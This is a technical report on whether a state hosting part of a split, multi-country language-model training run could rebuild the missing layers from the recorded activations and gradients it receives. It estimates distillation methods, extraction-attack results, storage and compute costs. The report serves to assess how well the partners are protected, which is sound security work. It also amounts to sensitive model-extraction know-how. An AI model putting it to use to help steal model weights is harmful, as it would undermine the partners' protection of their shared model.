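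| | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original blocks | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| Substitutes, each given the original input | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 5% |
| Substitutes joined together | 2.1 | 4.41 | 9.26 | 16% |
| Joined, after retraining block 3 | 2.1 | 4.41 | 8 | none |

Each substitute has an error of only 5% when the state tests it separately, but the joined model has an error of 16%. In a real model, some errors would cancel and others would grow, depending on how the later layers responded to them.

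The last row shows how end-to-end training can repair this. The state runs the joined model, compares the final result with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Here block 3 learns to multiply by about 1.81, which makes it a worse copy of the original block but gives the right final answer. Because end-to-end training aims to make the whole model work, individual blocks may become less like the ones they replaced.

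Bercovich and colleagues describe this mismatch as the main limitation of block-wise training. In their tests, a model assembled by picking the replacement with the most parameters for each layer scored 23.12 on MMLU, no better than guessing. A random selection from the same trained blocks scored 66.02 even after 10 billion tokens of further training. Poor choices of block contributed to both failures, so compounding errors alone don't explain them. But the results show that blocks which had each learned to copy the original could still make a bad model together.

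Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. End-to-end training of a smaller model that the team derived from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its MMLU score only from 65.25 to 65.46, but raised its MT-Bench score from 7.29 to 8.25, close to the original model's 8.34.

The choice of loss for the end-to-end stage also matters. In a test on Nemotron-51B with about five billion tokens, Bercovich and colleagues found that training only to predict the text left MMLU almost unchanged and lowered MT-Bench from 8.67 to 7.71. Training to match the original's predictions and activations raised MMLU to 79.61 and MT-Bench to 8.87. They suspect that text prediction made the model overfit to their data, which differed from Meta's. This would be less of a problem for a host state, because its log comes from the original training text.

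The state at C could use the more successful loss if it has kept the weights its last layers had at the time, because it can then recreate the original's predictions. It would lack the activations between the missing layers, which Bercovich and colleagues also matched, but they found that matching predictions alone still raised MMLU to 79.33.

Compounding errors would therefore be a limited obstacle for this state, because in a simple pipeline it trains a single substitute that starts from exact text, and the only join is at a₂. They would be a bigger obstacle in layouts that give a state several separate gaps to fill. With loop placement in the 12-layer example, the state at C would need one substitute for layers 1–4 and another for layers 7–10, with its own layers 5–6 in between.

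### What a fixed log cannot supply

Compression engineers can run the original model on any text, as often as they like, but a host state has only the inputs and outputs that crossed the boundary while it was recording. If its substitute performs badly on legal questions, for instance, the state can't run the missing layers to generate more examples.

The state also can't test how those layers would respond to a slightly wrong input. In the loop layout, the first substitute's errors would reach layers 7–10, and the log doesn't record how the original layers would have responded to them. This limitation matters less because the log does contain the correct output for the same text, so the state can train the second substitute to produce that output from the imperfect input. Block 3 in the numerical example was trained this way.

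The range of text in the log should rarely be the limiting factor, since the log would contain the same broad mixture that trained the model. Block-wise training can also work with a narrow range of text when it starts from the original weights. Bercovich and colleagues repeated their block-wise training using only English books from Project Gutenberg, an archive made up mostly of literature. The MMLU score fell from 78.39 to 74.84, and the score on its science and technology questions fell from 70.35 to 64.5. Much of the scientific knowledge was presumably already in the weights, but substitutes that started from random weights would have to learn it from the log.

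There would be a bigger gap if the log covered only the main training run, because developers later train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, which changes its weights. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) studied whether general text is enough to copy a model that has had this later training. They removed every second layer from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but kept the last one, and trained the smaller model end to end on one billion tokens to match the original. They then made models of intermediate sizes by putting groups of original layers back.

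When trained only on general text, the small and medium-sized models did badly at mathematics and at following instructions, even though they started with weights from the original model, which did both well. The results improved greatly when the team replaced half of that text with worked answers to mathematical questions, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

A host state that wanted to copy the finished model would therefore need to keep recording through the later training. If the partners did that training at a single trusted site, the log would cover only the earlier model, and the state would have to do its own instruction and reasoning training on an imperfect copy.

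Even a complete log differs from the data used in all these experiments, because the original layers were still learning while the state recorded them. This affects how much of the log is useful, and therefore how much data the state must store and train on. Puzzle's one billion tokens is far too low an estimate for a block of many layers with no inherited weights. But the BERT results suggest that a state could make up for not having the original weights by training for much longer.

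## What have attacks on split networks recovered, and do recorded gradients help?

Distillation on complete pairs uses only the activations in a traffic log, but the log also contains a gradient for each activation. These gradients could be most useful to the host state at site A, which receives a gradient for every token but never an output from the layers it lacks. Researchers have attacked small image classifiers from almost the same position. Gradients helped them when few layers were missing and the weights had stopped changing, but training on real data usually worked better.

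### What one gradient pair reveals

Suppose a missing stage turns an input u into an output v. Its *Jacobian*, J, is the matrix of derivatives of every number in v with respect to every number in u, so it describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input. During back-propagation, the stage receives gᵥ = ∂L/∂v and sends back gᵤ = ∂L/∂u. The chain rule links the two:

gᵤ = Jᵀgᵥ,

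where Jᵀ is the transpose of J (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The two vectors, recorded for the same text at the same step, form a *gradient pair*. A pair gives one product of the matrix, which is much less than the matrix itself.

For example, let the stage multiply a vector of two numbers by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). If gᵥ is (1, 1), then gᵤ is the sum of the rows, (2, 4). Other matrices fit this pair equally well:

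| Rows of the matrix | gᵤ when gᵥ = (1, 1) | Output when u = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (0, 3), the original | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 3) and (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) and (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |

A recorded output would rule out the second matrix but not the third. The third is still wrong, because it maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 1), while the original maps it to (2, 0). A second gradient pair with gᵥ = (1, −1) would identify the original matrix, because it gives the difference between the rows.

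Recovering the Jacobian J of a linear stage with activations of length d would require d such pairs with independent directions. Real stages are nonlinear, so J changes with the input. If each text passes through the model only once, the log holds just one product from each of an enormous number of Jacobians.

Each Jacobian is also very large, because attention lets a token's input affect the outputs of later tokens. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3 405B, u and v each contain about 134 million numbers, and J has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ entries. Roughly half of these entries are zero, since a token cannot affect earlier ones, and one gradient pair gives 134 million equations for the remaining entries.

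### Which states receive useful gradients

A recorded gradient gives a state new information only if the missing layers helped compute it. In a simple pipeline, the state at site C has the best activation data but no such gradient. Site C calculates g₂ from a₂, the labels and its own weights, and the gradient at the other end of the missing block stays at site A. If the model uses the same vocabulary matrix at both ends, C may receive A's weight gradient for that matrix, but that gradient is summed over every occurrence of a token in the batch.

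The state at site A is better placed, because g₁ depends on the weights at both B and C. It also has a₁ and can work out the labels, which are the next tokens, from the text. It could therefore use *gradient matching*, which means training a substitute for B and C to return the same gradient as the originals did for the same activations and labels.

The gradient g₁ depends on C's full predictions, although these never leave site C. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a token is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is correct. So every probability affects g₁, but only through the Jacobians of all the missing layers, which the state doesn't know.

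| Host state at | Missing layers | Gradient computed by them | Can it match gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | g₁ | Yes |
| B | C | g₂ | Only if it can recover the labels |
| C | A and B | none | No |
| A and C, pooling logs | B | g₁, with g₂ as the gradient entering B | Yes, alongside complete activation pairs |

A single state would have both kinds of pair if an interleaved schedule gave it the layers on each side of a gap.

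### Training on derivatives as well as outputs

Matching another network's derivatives is an established technique. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) adds a loss term that penalises differences between the copy's derivatives and the original's. Computing a full Jacobian takes a lot of work, so the paper also describes multiplying it by a random vector and matching only the product. A gradient pair has the same form, with gᵥ in place of the random vector. The log therefore covers only directions that affected the loss. These directions matter most for prediction, but matching them leaves the stage's other behaviour unconstrained.

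Derivatives made the copies more accurate, especially when training data were scarce. Sobolev training greatly reduced the error on six of seven mathematical test functions. The exception was a very bumpy function, where derivatives at a few points are a poor guide to the shape elsewhere. Copies of agents that play three Atari games also matched the originals' choices in new situations more closely when trained with derivatives. A host state would have plenty of data, so it should expect a smaller benefit. These experiments also matched outputs and used originals whose weights were fixed. They are closer to the situation of a state with data from both sides of a gap than to that of the state at A.

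*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) showed that matching Jacobians is equivalent to distillation with noise added to the inputs, and that it improved distillation on image datasets. This suggests that gradient pairs could help when a country has to replace several stages, because they partially estimate how the original layers would have responded to errors from a replacement stage earlier in the network.

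Under ideal conditions, gradients can reveal the weights exactly. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out that the gradient of a linear model with one output is its list of weights. They also give a method for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The gradient of such a network stays the same until a change in the input switches a unit on or off. The method finds these switching points by binary search along a line, then takes the difference between the gradients on either side of each point. Each difference gives one unit's weights, apart from their sign, which the method then determines from the network's outputs. For h units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h.

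The state can't run this search from a traffic log, because it can't choose inputs just on either side of a switching point. The state at A would also lack the outputs needed to settle the signs. Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to a network with even one more layer. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery of the weights impractical for models with billions of parameters. But a host state only needs layers that work about as well as the originals.

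### An attack from site A's position

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) tested this less exact kind of copying. In split federated learning, several clients run a network's first layers on their own data, and a server runs the rest. The clients send activations and labels to the server and get activation gradients back, but never see its predictions. The attacker is a client that knows the design of the server's layers but not their weights. The state at site A would be in much the same position, with the layers at B and C in place of the server's.

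The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model classified 91.89% of test images correctly. Li and colleagues tried five ways of training a substitute for the server's layers, starting from random weights each time.

| Attack | Method | Images the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | Uses gradients to change random images until the server readily assigns them to a chosen class, then trains on them | none |
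| GAN | Trains a second network to generate images of this kind | none |
| Gradient matching | Trains the substitute to return the server's gradients | similar ones, from CIFAR-100 |
| Train | Trains on labelled images in the ordinary way, without gradients | part of the real training set |
| SoftTrain | As Train, but uses gradients to estimate how closely each wrong class resembles the right one | part of the real training set |

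They tested each attack during fine-tuning, when the server's weights were frozen or barely changing, and during training from scratch, when the weights changed throughout the run. When the server was trained from scratch, the attackers waited until late in training to collect gradients. The table shows the percentage of test images that the completed model classified correctly. Guessing would score 10%. The baseline is a complete network trained on the same real images without using the client's layers.

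| Attack | Fine-tuning, 2 layers missing | 5 missing | 8 missing | From scratch, 2 layers missing | 5 missing | 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 | 85.99 | 35.58 | 15.34 |
| GAN | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 | 85.99 | 40.03 | 17.49 |
| Gradient matching | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 | 53.06 | 12.13 | 10.88 |
| Train | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 | 90.58 | 89.86 | 78.64 |
| SoftTrain | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 | 90.31 | 87.02 | 56.78 |
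| Baseline | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 | 72.63 | 72.63 | 72.63 |

Train, SoftTrain and the baseline used 1,000 real images for fine-tuning but 5,000 for training from scratch, so their scores in the two settings are not directly comparable.

When only two layers were missing and the weights were nearly fixed, every attack matched the original. With five missing, only the two attacks that had real training images stayed above 90%. With eight missing, gradient matching was barely better than guessing. The columns for eight missing layers are the closest comparison to the state at site A, which would lack two thirds of the model, equivalent to between seven and eight of VGG-11's 11 layers.

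The results for training from scratch are worse than the article's text suggests. The text gives about 86% accuracy for attacks without training images when five layers are missing, but the article's table lists that score for two missing layers. With five missing, the best of these attacks reached 40%.

Attacks were also less successful on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gradient matching during fine-tuning equalled the original model's accuracy with two layers missing. With five missing, it scored 1.28%, compared with 1% for guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, even Train scored 10 points below the original with two layers missing.

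Depth is only part of the explanation. Gradient matching worked far better on MobileNetV2, another image classifier. With five blocks of layers missing during CIFAR-10 fine-tuning, it scored 91.86%, against 93.82% for the original. When the network was training from scratch, the score was only 17.81%.

### Why training on real images worked better

Train was among the best attacks even though it used no gradients. It had correct labels and the exact first layers, which turned images into features useful for classification. In fine-tuning with five layers missing, Train reached 90.82% with 1,000 images, while the baseline, which lacked those first layers, reached 49.64% with the same images. Most of this gap therefore came from the layers the attacker already held. These layers helped less when the attacker held fewer of them. With eight layers missing from a network trained from scratch,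 Train beat the baseline by only 6 points.

The equivalent of Train for the state at site A is ordinary training on the text, starting with the first third of the model. The state would have all of the training text instead of a small sample, but it would face much of the original training cost. Train's high scores are therefore poor evidence that the missing layers can be recovered from recorded traffic.

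Combining ordinary training with gradient matching might seem the obvious improvement. Li and colleagues tried it and found that the gradient term could make the substitute worse. They report that the two losses were incompatible and that the ordinary loss usually dominated, but they give no figures. Their other experiments suggest several reasons why gradient matching is difficult:

- **It is hard to optimise.** With many layers missing, the substitute failed to converge. Networks can make similar predictions with different derivatives, so matching gradients may pull the weights away from values that predict well. The method also needs derivatives of derivatives, which are slow to compute. Training the substitute took 5,523 seconds, compared with 313 for Train.
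- **It depends on the exact design.** In one test with five layers missing, accuracy was 65.77% when the substitute had the same design as the original, but between 11% and 18% when it was slightly longer, shorter, wider or thinner. A host state would probably know the design from taking part in the project.
- **It needs gradients from nearly the same weights.** During training from scratch, the same image produced very different gradients in different epochs (passes through the data). Gradient matching achieved meaningful accuracy only when the attacker used gradients from the last ten training steps.

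A log of a frontier training run would have the same problem with changing weights, but each step would contain far more data. In the Llama 3 405B run that *CrossPipe* simulates, ten steps cover about 168 million tokens. Li and colleagues' results don't show whether that would be enough for gradient matching to work.

Adding gradients to real data did help in one case. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 62 classes, SoftTrain scored 74.46% with five layers missing and nearly fixed weights, while Train scored 67.70%. The original model scored 74.62%. But SoftTrain had to send each image to the server once with each possible label.

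A passive log has no chosen queries. It contains only one gradient for each activation, calculated with the true next tokens. Craft and GAN rely on chosen queries because they send artificial images to the server, and the gradient matching attack sent each image with several labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes active attackers, who manipulate training, from passive ones, who follow the protocol. When the original model was being trained from scratch, the active queries Li and colleagues tested lowered its accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Without such queries, the state could still use Train, or a weaker form of gradient matching with only one label for each prediction.

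### Estimating the inputs and the layers together

The state at site B has a different problem with A's layers, because it has their outputs but not the text that went in. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tested whether an attacker could estimate the inputs and the layers together. The attacker is a server that receives activations from a client and follows the training protocol. It knows the design of the client's layers but has no weights or training images.

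The server starts with random weights for the copied layers and a guess at the input image. It repeatedly adjusts the image and then the weights, one at a time, to bring the layers' output closer to the recorded activations. The activations alone don't determine both the weights and the image. In a linear layer, for example, halving the weights and doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. The method also favours smooth images, which rules out some wrong answers.

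The table gives the classification accuracy achieved with the copied layers.

| Layers copied | MNIST (original: 98%) | Fashion-MNIST (88%) | CIFAR-10 (71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45 | 86.11 | 58.03 |
| 2 | 95.69 | 84.34 | 54.02 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 81.24 | 55.15 |
| 4 | 76.27 | 66.17 | 43.69 |
| 5 | 65.27 | 11.54 | 46.75 |
| 6 | 63.30 | 16.12 | 18.54 |

MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both easier to classify than CIFAR-10's photographs. Copying up to three layers worked well on both datasets, but accuracy dropped sharply when four or more were copied. On CIFAR-10, copying even one layer lowered accuracy by 13 points.

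This attack uses no gradients. It shows that a site can learn something about earlier layers from their outputs alone, but the method would not transfer easily to text. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so gradual adjustment can't turn one into another, and text has no obvious equivalent of smoothness. If the state at B could recover the text by other means, it would do better to use that text for distillation on complete pairs than to estimate everything together.

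### From image classifiers to language models

An attacker can request a gradient for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more. The missing part would also be much deeper. In an 80-layer model split into thirds, the state at A would lack about 53 layers, while gradient matching on VGG-11 failed with eight missing. The VGG-11 comparison may be misleading, because gradient matching worked much better on MobileNetV2, which is like a language model in that many of its blocks add their input to their output. Li and colleagues did not test whether this feature explains the difference.

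A language model's log would contain far more gradients, since the model makes a prediction for every token. But each gradient would be harder to interpret, because changing a token's activation at the boundary affects the next prediction and, through attention, later ones as well. The token's gradient is the sum of these effects.

Most recent tests on transformers have not examined whether an attacker can train replacement stages. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, sort attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation, and include stealing a network's function only as a subtype of data reconstruction. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measure how much gradients help an observer of GPT-2 traffic recover text when the observer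 already has weights for the layers before the split.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest transformer experiment on rebuilding a model. It comes from Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, and considers an attacker who collects every stage of a model, but at different times. The system regularly multiplies the activations at each boundary by a random invertible matrix and builds the inverse into the next stage. The complete model works as before, but stages copied at different times do not work together.

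The team joined mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B and trained the result on ordinary text. At first it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Training it to a modest level of accuracy took at least 60% of the computing power needed to reach that level from scratch. Having a model's weights can therefore save surprisingly little computing power if the layers don't fit together. This attacker had all the layers in altered form, while the state at A would have a third of them, correctly joined, so the 60% figure does not transfer directly.

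Recorded activations could let the attacker make that repair with very little computation. If the attacker had activations from the same text at both times, it could use ordinary linear algebra to calculate the matrix needed to join the stages. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the inputs would have to be identical, and argue that the system's operators could easily prevent it.

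None of these transformer studies trains substitute layers on recorded gradients. A useful first test would be to remove some middle layers from a small language model and train substitutes on activations recorded at both ends of the gap, with and without gradient pairs. Repeating the test with data recorded while the original model was still being trained would show whether any benefit remains when the weights are changing. A second test, for the state at A, would have to withhold the outputs and supply only the text, a₁ and g₁. Until someone runs that second test, gradient matching is an unproven addition to ordinary training for that state.

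## How much traffic must be recorded, and what would training on it cost?

The longer a host state records, the more data it must store and the more it costs to train on the full log. No one knows how many tokens a substitute stage would need, but the costs are easy to calculate for any assumed number, and some parts of the log are clearly more useful than others.

### A teacher that keeps changing

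The original layers keep changing during training, so if site C's host records a₂ for the same sentence in March and in June, the recordings will differ, and no substitute can reproduce both. With a squared-error loss, the substitute learns to output their average. If one number in a₂ was 1.0 in March and 1.2 in June, it learns to output 1.1, which neither version of the model produced.

Small differences may do little harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made the final pre-trained version of its largest Llama 3 model by averaging the weights of several late checkpoints (saved copies). Averaging outputs should give similar results to averaging weights when the checkpoints are close together.

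Large differences are a bigger problem because C's layers change along with the earlier ones. By June, C's layers may use the 500th number in the vector for a different purpose, so a substitute trained on the March format would not work with them.

Old recordings would still have some value if the state had kept old copies of its own stage, because it could use them to recreate the model's predictions at that time. Those predictions would remain usable after the internal format changed, because they are always probabilities over the same vocabulary, but they would come from a less capable model. A state with data from both sides of a gap has a harder problem, because the formats of both the inputs and the outputs change.

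### How fast activations change

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model through two trillion tokens of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stayed constant throughout. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly.

These sets of neurons kept changing throughout training. After allowing for measurement noise, 40% of a typical set changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in the run, and 30% still did near the end. Yet where Python's grammar determines the next token, the model's predictions mostly stopped improving within the first 4% of training. A changing group of neurons thus produced the same behaviour, which suggests that old predictions would stay useful for longer than old activations. This evidence covers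 only simple grammar, which a model learns early.

Wilam measured neurons inside the layers, whereas a traffic log contains the vectors that pass between layers. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) studied the updates that each layer adds to those vectors, which are closer to what a log contains. Using the Pythia family of public models, it compared the updates at many points in training with those at the last checkpoint. After 20% of training, the average similarity in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention parts, where 1 is the maximum. It was around 0.5 in the two smallest models. Earlier layers settled sooner than later ones at every model size.

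These results are less encouraging for a host state than they look, because the similarity measure, CKA, ignores rotation and scale. If training rotated every activation vector in the same way, CKA would remain at 1, but C's layers could no longer use the old vectors. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a disagreement between CKA and direct measurements of activation movement in a model fine-tuned on seven tasks in turn. The training method with the lowest CKA on mathematics had moved the activations less than another method had.

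*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used a different measure and also found less stability. In Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers became stable, and only in the last third of training.

None of these studies shows how much worse a substitute becomes when its targets are, say, 10,000 steps old, and other researchers have made conflicting assumptions about this. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) assume in *All is Not Lost* that a machine that drops out of a training run and returns later has weights too outdated to use. Long and colleagues built their scrambling system to stop attackers from combining stages copied at different times, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training already made such stages incompatible. Researchers could test this with little compute by running the same text through two public checkpoints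 and comparing the vectors at a chosen layer.

### Why the end of the run is worth most

Most developers lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so the weights change less with each step. For Llama 3 405B, Meta raised the rate to a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and planned to lower it from there to 8 × 10⁻⁷ along a cosine curve.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests how much difference this makes. In its fine-tuning experiments, the model's behaviour changed at a speed proportional to the learning rate. Random noise in the updates also made its internal representations drift at a speed proportional to the square of the learning rate. The table applies both rules to Meta's schedule.

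| Progress through the schedule | Learning rate | Behavioural change per step, relative to peak | Random drift per step, relative to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the decline | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 51% | 26% |
| 75% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| End | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 0.01% |

Under these rules, random drift would be about 200 times slower at the 90% mark than at the halfway point, though the rules may not hold exactly for pre-training. Wilam found that change slowed for all 169 Python elements when the learning rate fell, but the developers changed the mix of training text at the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

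The text at the end of a run may also be more useful. Meta increased the share of mathematics during training and added more recent web pages in the later stages. Near the end, it also used about 800 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents, with sequences up to about 128,000 tokens long. A log of only the last few hours would therefore consist mostly of very long sequences.

Meta's report says that the company reduced the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens. This may be a misprint for 40 billion, because 40 million tokens would be fewer than three batches, which leaves little room for averaging several checkpoints. Forty million tokens would also be far too few for a host state to train a large substitute, while 40 billion might make a useful log from a teacher that was barely changing.

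A log of pre-training alone would also omit the later training on instructions and human preferences. Meta did six rounds of this training on Llama 3 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about 12 times the rate at the end of the pre-training schedule, so the teacher started to change faster again.

### How much storage a log needs

Llama 3 405B is a convenient example because Meta has published its details. Meta has also published the weights, so nobody needs to reconstruct the model. Each token's activation contains 16,384 numbers, which take up 32,768 bytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a log of the full run would need about 511 petabytes (511 million gigabytes) for each boundary and direction.

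The state at site C needs to record only the activations arriving from B, because it can recalculate the gradients it sends back. It also needs the text, which at 4 bytes per token adds only 62 terabytes (0.06 petabytes) for the whole run.

The table shows the storage needed for shorter recordings. The token counts are assumptions, and the times assume that Meta's 16,384 chips ran without interruption at their reported speed, which gives about 2.7 million tokens per second. A run spread over several countries would probably be slower.

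| Tokens recorded | Share of the run | Recording time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.3% | 5 hours | 1.6 petabytes |
| 500 billion | 3.2% | 2 days | 16 petabytes |
| 1.56 trillion | 10% | 7 days | 51 petabytes |
| 15.6 trillion | 100% | 67 days | 511 petabytes |

Meta's storage system for the project held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers. A full log would need more than twice that capacity, but a log of 50 billion tokens would fill less than 1% of the system. The system could also easily write the data fast enough, since the activations would arrive at 88 gigabytes per second and it could sustain 2,000.

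The state could also halve the log by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) notes that activations have a lot of low-rank structure, meaning that most of the information lies in far fewer dimensions than the vector's full length, so more aggressive compression should be possible. Compression is risky during training because errors build up from one stage to the next, but they don't build up in a log because each recorded vector is only a target for the substitute.

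Storage is therefore a serious obstacle to keeping all the traffic, but not to keeping the most useful part, which comes near the end of the run. The main practical difficulty is knowing when the run is about to end. A state taking part would probably know the schedule. If it didn't, it could record continuously and delete the oldest data, or keep a small sample from the whole run.

### When the sites compress their traffic

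A multi-country version of the Llama run would probably have to compress the traffic itself. The 88 gigabytes per second in this example is about 700 gigabits per second, but *CrossPipe* measured 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second on connections between distant cloud regions.

*Subspace Networks* (2025), from Pluralis Research, reports up to 100-fold compression of activations and gradients with no loss in training progress. The method confines them to a small set of directions chosen in advance, so the next stage can reconstruct the full vectors.

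*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small network called an encoder at each boundary, which reduces the activation to a short code, and a decoder on the other side, which expands it again. Both are trained along with the rest of the model. In a test model with two billion parameters, the code contained 32 numbers instead of 4,096, a 128-fold reduction. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the data crossing a boundary in each direction fell from 8 mebibytes to 64 kibibytes.

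After 26 billion tokens, the compressed model had a perplexity of 21.77, compared with 21.75 for an ordinary model. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The comparison favours ResBM because the compressed model used a newer optimizer, Muon, which also made the ordinary model learn faster when used to train it. ResBM is still much faster over slow links. At 80 megabits per second, its fastest version processed 7,837 tokens per second, compared with 609 for the uncompressed model.

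If the same 128-fold reduction worked for Llama 3 405B, each token would need 256 bytes. The link would have to carry about 5.5 gigabits per second, close to the fastest that Chen and colleagues measured. The full log would shrink from 511 petabytes to 4 petabytes, and 50 billion tokens would take 13 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. ResBM's results come from a model 200 times smaller than Llama, so applying the same reduction to Llama is an assumption.

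Compression therefore removes storage as an obstacle, and it doesn't hide the data from Site C, which receives it and has the decoder as part of its own stage. Site C's later layers get all their information about the text through the code, so a substitute that produced the same code would work exactly as well as the original layers.

Compression might make the replacement stages harder to train. If two thirds of the model is missing, 50 billion tokens supply about 3,000 target numbers per missing parameter without compression, but only 24 with 128-fold compression. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because many of the uncompressed numbers are redundant. No experiment has compared training with and without compression.

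Some compression methods could also expose the training text. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* describes Subspace Networks as adding a fixed offset, taken from the token embeddings, at every stage. If the offset depends on the token, as embeddings normally do, every site needs the list of tokens, and a middle site would receive the text that this layout was supposed to keep from it. Partners should check for this before choosing a compression method.

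### What the training would cost

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four during back-propagation. For Llama 3 405B this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's figure.

A host state training a substitute to match recorded activations has to run only the missing layers, so N is the number of missing parameters. The share of the original compute required is the missing fraction of the model multiplied by the fraction of the original tokens used. Replacing a quarter of the model with a tenth of the tokens would take 2.5% of the original run's compute.

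The next table uses the same assumed token counts as before. A coalition of three of four equal partners would lack a quarter of the model, and the state at C in a three-site pipeline would lack two thirds. The last column assumes 1,024 chips, each running at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reported.

| Tokens used | A quarter missing | Two thirds missing | Time on 1,024 chips, two thirds missing |
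|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 3.0 × 10²² (0.08%) | 8.1 × 10²² (0.2%) | 2 days |
| 500 billion | 3.0 × 10²³ (0.8%) | 8.1 × 10²³ (2.1%) | 23 days |
| 1.56 trillion | 9.5 × 10²³ (2.5%) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (6.7%) | 71 days |
| 15.6 trillion | 9.5 × 10²⁴ (25%) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ (67%) | 2 years |

The range is very wide, and the evidence on distillation doesn't settle where in it the true figure lies. Fifty billion tokens is 50 times what Puzzle used to repair parts that had inherited the original weights, and about four times what the BERT study used to train much smaller copies from random weights. It may well be too few for the block of more than 80 layers that the state at C would have to replace in Llama's 126-layer model. Training on a few hundred billion tokens would still be easy for a government that already hosts a third of the original computing power.

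The estimates leave out the failed attempts the state would probably need before it found good settings, and any end-to-end training afterwards. Long sequences also take more compute than the formula suggests, because the work done by attention grows with the square of the sequence length. For Llama 3 405B, attention adds about 4% to the compute at 8,192 tokens per sequence, and would add roughly two thirds if single documents filled sequences of 131,072 tokens. Recordings from the very end of the run, which have the most stable teacher, would therefore take the most compute to train on unless the state used only the beginning of each sequence. The targets would still be correct, since a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens.

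For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the experts that process a given token, so training a substitute would take less compute than if every expert processed every token.

Storage would be a smaller part of the cost of an attack on a frontier model than on a smaller model. Aboudib and colleagues cite a rule that, as activations get wider, computation grows with the cube of the width but traffic only with the square. Doubling the width would therefore double the computation for each byte that crosses the boundary.

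### Training the missing layers without a log

A state that already has a third of the model could also train the rest on ordinary text, so the traffic log is useful only to the extent that it saves resources compared with doing that.

To train the substitute by predicting text, the state at C must also run its own layers. It can keep the weights of those layers fixed, which reduces their work from six operations per parameter to four. Each token then takes 89% as much computation as in the original run, compared with 67% when the substitute only has to match a₂. The log would therefore save a quarter of the computation even if it didn't reduce the number of tokens needed. The table shows the saving under different assumptions, as a share of the original run's computation.

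| Tokens needed without a log | Tokens needed with a log | Cost without a log | Cost with a log | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion | 50 billion | 89% | 0.2% | 89% |
| 15.6 trillion | 1.56 trillion | 89% | 6.7% | 82% |
| 1.56 trillion | 50 billion | 8.9% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| 1.56 trillion | 1.56 trillion | 8.9% | 6.7% | 2.2% |

How much the state saves by recording traffic depends mostly on how much training it would need without the recordings. If it would need all 15.6 trillion tokens, recording could reduce a project as large as the original run to a modest one. If the state could use its own third of the model to rebuild the rest with a tenth of the tokens, splitting the model would offer little protection against a well-funded state, even if that state recorded nothing.

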